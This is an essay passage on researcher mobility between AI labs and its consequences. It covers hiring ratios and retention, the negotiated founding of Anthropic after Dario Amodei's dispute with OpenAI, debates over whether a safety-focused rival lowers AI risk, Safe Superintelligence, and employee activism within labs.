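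However, the law alone is not enough. Fallick and colleagues found that Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, though they were under the same law as the state's computer workers. James Rebitzer explained the difference in *In Silicon Valley, Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation*. When nobody knows which technical approach will work, it helps if many firms try different ones and workers move to whichever succeeds. This advantage disappears in most industries, where it is easier to design a product from parts made specially to fit together.

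The comparison covers only one group of workers, and Californian computer clusters may have shared other features that encouraged people to move. It also measures how often people changed jobs, not how much their employers invented.

### The employers' reply

Employers object that they will not pay to develop know-how if employees leave and take it with them. Fallick and colleagues agree that job-hopping can "reduce incentives to invest in new knowledge".

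An invented example shows how the cost arises. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a new process that will earn it $15 million if no rival learns it. If an engineer takes the process to a competitor, the firm's earnings halve to $7.5 million. With a probability p that this happens, the firm expects to earn

15 − 7.5p

in millions of dollars, and it breaks even at p = 2/3. Above that it drops the project, and then neither firm has the process. Below it the firm goes ahead, and the rival may get a benefit it never paid for. Mobility can therefore help a whole industry even when it hurts the firm that did the research, as long as it doesn't stop the research altogether. Silicon Valley's record makes it hard to believe that chipmakers usually reached that point.

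Employers in California can still use trade-secret law, which forbids people to take or use valuable information that a firm keeps confidential. This is harder to enforce than a non-compete because the employer must identify the secret and show that a former employee misused it, not just that the person joined a rival. A stolen notebook is good evidence, but the kind of knowledge that Jay Last said was "in our heads" leaves much less evidence, and a good engineer can hardly avoid using it.

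### Hiring between AI labs

The same dispute now concerns researchers who know how to train AI models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has attracted many more of these researchers. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1.

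These ratios probably exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because it was smaller and had fewer people to lose. If OpenAI had employed four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both firms had been equally willing to switch, the ratio would still have been four to one. SignalFire's retention rates for staff hired over the previous two years avoid this problem.

| Company | Retention rate, 2025 |
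|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recent hires as Anthropic did, even though many more people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. John Jumper's move to Anthropic in June 2026 was a prominent loss, but one departure is weak evidence of DeepMind's overall retention rate.

DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where California's rule doesn't apply. Nolan writes that the company reportedly held some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries. This is kinder than an unpaid ban, but it still keeps know-how from rivals while that know-how loses value. Labs release new models every few months, so a researcher who waits a year will know much less about current methods. Skill at choosing good experiments should last longer.

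OpenAI, in San Francisco, has had to rely more on money. It reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in additional equity to keep people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Fairchild Camera also used stock options to try to keep managers in the 1960s, but it started too late to keep Charles Sporck.

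Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired about 20 people from the company before she announced her own lab, Thinking Machines, in February 2025. The lab raised about $2 billion that July at a valuation of about $12 billion. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two other researchers were leaving, one for OpenAI.

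The two companies disagreed about Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that two days before Murati fired Zoph, he had told her he was thinking of leaving. Simo also wrote that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman anonymously that money was the main reason for the departures, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman also suggest that new labs may struggle to get enough computing power, and that some staff may have disliked the lack of a clear product plan. None of the eight went back to Shockley. When founders return to the parent firm, it recovers their skills and probably gains some of what they learned while away.

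### Copying without hiring anyone

Some know-how can now leave a lab even if no employee does. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a computer can copy exactly. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model on suitable hardware without knowing how to train it, whereas Shokin's engineers could do little with an American chip until they had learned to manufacture one. Labs can also leak ordinary program code by accident. In March 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had done this with the source code of its coding tool.

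A rival can even copy some of a model's behaviour without access to its internals, through a method called distillation. A developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The answers do not reveal how the first lab chose its data or ran its training, just as the SN-51 did not reveal the furnace temperatures used to make it. But a model's answers can be used to train another model, whereas nobody could make a second chip out of the first. The copier still needs computing power and engineers who can train a model, and will have to start again when the original developer releases a better one.

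## Anthropic and other safety-motivated departures from OpenAI

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, announced that he and six colleagues were leaving to start an AI company focused on safety. That company, Anthropic, is now about as valuable as OpenAI. Most of the detail about the break comes from two long articles published in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* published one in March, based on interviews with people at both companies, and To Vima republished it. Kevin Roose published the other in *The Atlantic* in September. Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). A second summary, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, adds details from Roose's article.

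### The negotiated exit

Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016. The next year he argued in a 26-page internal paper that AI models become more intelligent mainly by becoming larger. He then led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. By 2019 he was warning colleagues that commercial pressure might undo whatever OpenAI had achieved on safety, and he considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who studied how models improve with size, suggested starting a company instead.

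In 2020 the seven future founders opened a secret Slack channel named BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if talks fail. They discussed which researchers to take, where to find money, and how many specialised chips they would need to train models.

Meanwhile, Amodei was giving Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, his conditions for staying. In Roose's account, the main one was that Amodei's safety team could block the release of a new product. Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped for a compromise. The *Journal* reports other demands, made when Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

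When the talks failed, the group hired lawyers and began negotiating what they called "the Divorce". Amodei's sister Daniela, also an OpenAI manager, led the negotiations for the founders. OpenAI gave them a few weeks to invite its employees to join them, after which they could not recruit from OpenAI for a year. They could take some internal research documents, and both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. California would not have enforced a non-compete against the founders, so OpenAI had to bargain for other protections.

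Amodei announced the departures near the end of a company-wide video meeting. Jack Clark, the head of policy and one of the seven, typed "I love you all" into the chat. Their screens then went black because OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, cut off their email and locked their laptops. A few hours later they held their first meeting as a new company. Within weeks, nearly a dozen employees besides Amodei had left, according to the *Journal*.

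Amodei imagined a laboratory of about 50 people and estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would cost about $10 billion. Anthropic had some 160 employees in the summer of 2023 and now has several thousand. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17, which valued it at about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Each of the seven founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion. A week later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. OpenAI, still private, was valued at about $1.25 trillion.

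### The disputed motives

Amodei gives differing vision and a lack of trust as his reasons for leaving OpenAI. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI* quotes him telling Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo about the difference in vision. It contrasted a "market" company, such as OpenAI, which tries to do good by building and selling products, with a "public-good" company, which does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market. This is the kind of strategic disagreement described in Klepper and Thompson's theory of spin-offs.

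The distrust went back to 2017, when OpenAI needed money because Elon Musk, its main backer, was withdrawing. Five people told Roose that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had the idea of auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments. In the *Journal*'s version, Brockman took the idea from a presentation on international coordination by an adviser Amodei had hired, and the buyers would have included Russia and China. That December, Amodei wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and others that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI denies this account. It says it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

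Amodei later believed that Altman had misled him several times. Altman gave him a list of customers approved to test GPT-3, and Amodei then found a longer one. Amodei also fought over the terms of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not block this. It did not, and he thought Altman had deceived him about why. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

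Other quarrels had much less to do with safety. Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He felt Altman played down his work, and when Amodei became vice president in 2019, Altman promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei and his sister kept Brockman off the language-model project. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of organising complaints about him to the board, which they denied. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei used to win arguments by calling his position the morally right one, so that anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety. Some people at OpenAI still privately describe the Amodeis as hungry for power, and as hypocritical for warning about AI while speeding up its development.

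Amodei probably left OpenAI because of safety. He put his objection to the plan for governments in writing in 2017, before most of the quarrels over credit, and in 2019 emails he was already predicting that commercial pressure would win. But he had also concluded that Altman and Brockman should not control the technology, and he thought that he and his colleagues should control some of it instead, which is hard to separate from ambition. His demand for a veto is consistent with either motive, since he could have wanted it to stop unsafe products or simply to have power. His fortune is weak evidence of his motives in 2020, when he was planning a laboratory of 50 people.

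Both reconstructions rely heavily on people who took sides. The founders had promised not to criticise OpenAI, so their early public explanations are not much better as evidence. This restraint had ended by 2026. Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff and, according to Roose, had also called the company and Altman evil.

### Comparisons with the traitorous eight

Published comparisons between Anthropic's founders and the traitorous eight seem to be rare. Neither the *Journal*'s account nor the two Chinese summaries of Roose's account make one. Writers usually compare the split to the end of a marriage. It has been called the founders' "Divorce", and the title of 钛媒体's article translates as "Silicon Valley's most expensive breakup". The comparison with 1957 is therefore an informal analogy, and no well-known argument about Anthropic depends on it.

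"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind modern language models, had eight authors, the same number as the group that left Shockley's laboratory. Six of them later left to found AI companies, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). They went at different times and to different companies, so theirs was not a group departure like that of the Traitorous Eight.

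### Does a safer rival reduce the risk?

Anthropic's founders thought other people would build powerful AI with or without them. A company with one of the best models can study the dangers of the strongest systems directly, while outsiders have to work with weaker ones. Politicians are also more likely to listen to such a company, and it can show rivals that a safety measure is practical.

An invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if the existing lab builds AGI and a 10% chance if a more careful lab does. If each is equally likely to get there first, founding the careful lab lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. But competition may make both labs hurry. If hurrying adds d percentage points to the risk at each lab, the total becomes

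15 + d

and founding the careful lab reduces the risk only if d is below 5. The case improves if the existing lab copies some of its rival's precautions. If copying lowers the existing lab's own risk from 20% to 16%, the average falls to 13%, and the founders can tolerate a d of up to 7. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and people who disagree about Anthropic mostly disagree about their size.

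There is some evidence that rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to specific safety measures. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But Anthropic was not the only influence, because the British government was also asking AI companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic has since weakened its example by removing its commitment to pause development under certain conditions regardless of what its rivals were doing.

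In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) treats that removal as a concession to competition. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

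In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful alignment research, work with politicians on regulation, and real sacrifices. Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run, and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. Even so, Zarkesh is no longer confident that the company has made the world better. Zarkesh thinks it has pushed the frontier forward itself, helped Chinese developers, who learn from its models through distillation, and pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. Zarkesh also thinks its hostility toward competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

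Zarkesh thinks the acceleration and the hostility are connected. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. This justification weakens as its rivals look better, so its staff have a reason to think badly of them. In the invented example, Anthropic has an interest in overestimating the 20%. People who have left may have the opposite bias, because they want to believe they were right to go. But Zarkesh describes being proud of the work and finding it painful to think it had done harm, which makes the letter more persuasive than a rival's complaint would be.

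ChatGPT is the strongest example of competition bringing a release forward. Anthropic trained the first version of its own model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. That November, after rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks, *The Atlantic* reported in 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November and started a rush of products from other companies. Anthropic seems to have hurried OpenAI even though it had not released Claude. In a June 2026 story carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, Reuters similarly concluded that the generative AI boom "might not have arrived so quickly" without the rivalry.

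However, OpenAI already had the model it needed and Google had unreleased chatbots, so someone would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. The episode shows that Anthropic brought the release forward, but not by how much or whether the lost time would have been spent on safety.

Some of the acceleration also came before the founders left OpenAI. Amodei's 2017 paper pushed OpenAI towards large language models, and several of Anthropic's founders helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3. Critics reasonably cite this against the claim that the founders slowed the race. But Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Sutskever also supported scaling. This history is better evidence about the founders' judgement than about the effects of founding a second lab.

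Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, makes a moral objection that does not depend on dates. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is not sure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone's life because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the situation that makes it seem necessary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks good if its methods can solve the problems of AI safety, but that things look grim for everyone if those problems are much harder.

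A new frontier lab is also one more company that has to agree to a slowdown. Several chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, citing the companies' public statements as evidence. If Amodei's group had stayed, OpenAI could have slowed its own work without consulting them as competitors, though it would still have faced competition from Google.

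Although they compete, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and give a rough idea of how capable they are. Labs usually guard these figures, which could become the basis for an agreed speed limit. Zarkesh welcomes the disclosure as a peace offering but notes that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it would do well under it. The measure also misses much of what makes a model dangerous, including any training after it has learned to predict text.

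### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI when Amodei left and later tried to change its leadership. In 2023, at the request of other board members, he and some colleagues compiled about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents about Altman. The board dismissed Altman that November, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

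Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid the commercial pressure that had worried Amodei. Its founders said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and they would sell nothing before then. Investors put in $1 billion in 2024 and valued the company at $32 billion the following spring. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. By the end of that year, the company had released no product, and Sutskever had begun to doubt the original plan, partly because he thought people needed to see powerful AI in use to take it seriously.

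Safe Superintelligence has no chatbot on sale, so it has done less than Anthropic to speed up competitors' releases. It has also had less influence on those competitors, because it has no public model that outsiders can test and no safety practice that customers could demand from other companies. Its research may still prove valuable, but for now it mainly shows that a famous scientist could raise billions without promising a product soon, an option Anthropic's founders may not have had in 2021.

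### Researchers who stay

Other researchers try to change their employers without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite scientists who openly challenge their executives. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of these scientists had criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition for "pacing the frontier".

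Employees have a reason to exaggerate their part in these changes. OpenAI says it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash. The researchers probably sped up the changes, but executives who expected regulation anyway had good reason to help shape it.

Those who leave a lab and those who stay can also reinforce each other, even when the departure does not produce a new company. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in protest (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and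 Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then rose sharply, and that the executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further.

Researchers who stay also have more power when they could easily go elsewhere. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first to keep their best people. Anthropic has therefore probably strengthened the position of safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, including those who never intend to leave. But few employees are that hard to replace, and OpenAI will not accept everything they do. On 1 October 2026, it fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.
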